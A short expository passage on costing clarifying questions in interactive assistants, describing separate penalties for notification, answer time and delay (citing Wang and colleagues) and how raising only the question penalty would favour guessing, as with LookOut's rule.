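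A single penalty per question may still be too crude. Wang and colleagues use separate penalties for notifying a person, for the time the person spends answering and for each period of delay. If a driver hears "Which Bergheim?" and ignores it, the notification penalty still applies and the delay penalty keeps growing. An error can also do more harm when the user's load is higher. Raising only the penalty for questions would make the scores favour guessing at junctions, as LookOut's rule does when only that penalty rises.
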